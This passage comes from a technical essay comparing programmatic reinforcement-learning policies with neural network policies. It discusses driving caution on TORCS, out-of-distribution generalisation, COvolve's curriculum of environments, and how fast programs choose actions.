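This is easy to test, because the program's speed depends on a target engine speed that anyone can edit. One could raise that number in steps and see whether the program starts crashing on new tracks. One could also limit the original network's speed and see whether it then finishes those tracks.

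If the conjecture is right, the programs' caution was a side effect of the limits of their language and search. An engineer who wants a cautious driver can reward caution directly, whether the policy is a program or a network.

### The case that remains for programs

*Revisiting OOD Generalization in Programmatic RL*, a 2026 follow-up by the same group, examines performance on tasks that are "out of distribution" (OOD), meaning unlike the training tasks. It proposes that a type of policy, such as a program or a network, will generalise if some policy of that type can solve the new tasks and the training method can find it. These conditions resemble the two parts of the distillation gap, the loss from the language and the loss from search. On TORCS, Karel and parking, both programs and networks could express a good solution, and networks mainly needed better training to find it.

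On this account, programs may still have an advantage where networks can't easily learn what the task requires. SparseMaze, where a program found breadth-first search and a network failed, was meant as an example, although the program and the network had different information. Parking is a less clear example because most of the state machines failed there too.

Newer work on programs written by language models provides some further support. In *COvolve* (2026), a language model writes both programs and increasingly difficult environments to test them. Standard neural networks trained on the same tasks scored close to zero in the harder environments, even though they could observe everything. But the language model also failed when it had to write a program for the hardest environment straight away. The programs' success therefore depended on the gradual increase in difficulty, so it is hard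 to say how much the program form contributed. The experiments also tested how well each method learns difficult tasks, not how well a finished policy transfers to new ones.

Programs can also run quickly. *Code to Control* (2026) reports that its programs choose an action in 11.4 microseconds, compared with 76.5 for a PPO network.

A restricted language can also keep programs from relying on irrelevant information. Programs in the Karel language can test only local conditions, so they don't depend on the size of the grid, though no one planned this. Rajabpour and colleagues, by contrast, had to work out which inputs to remove from their networks. But the restriction is a drawback when the missing information matters, as it does for a driver who can't see the next bend.
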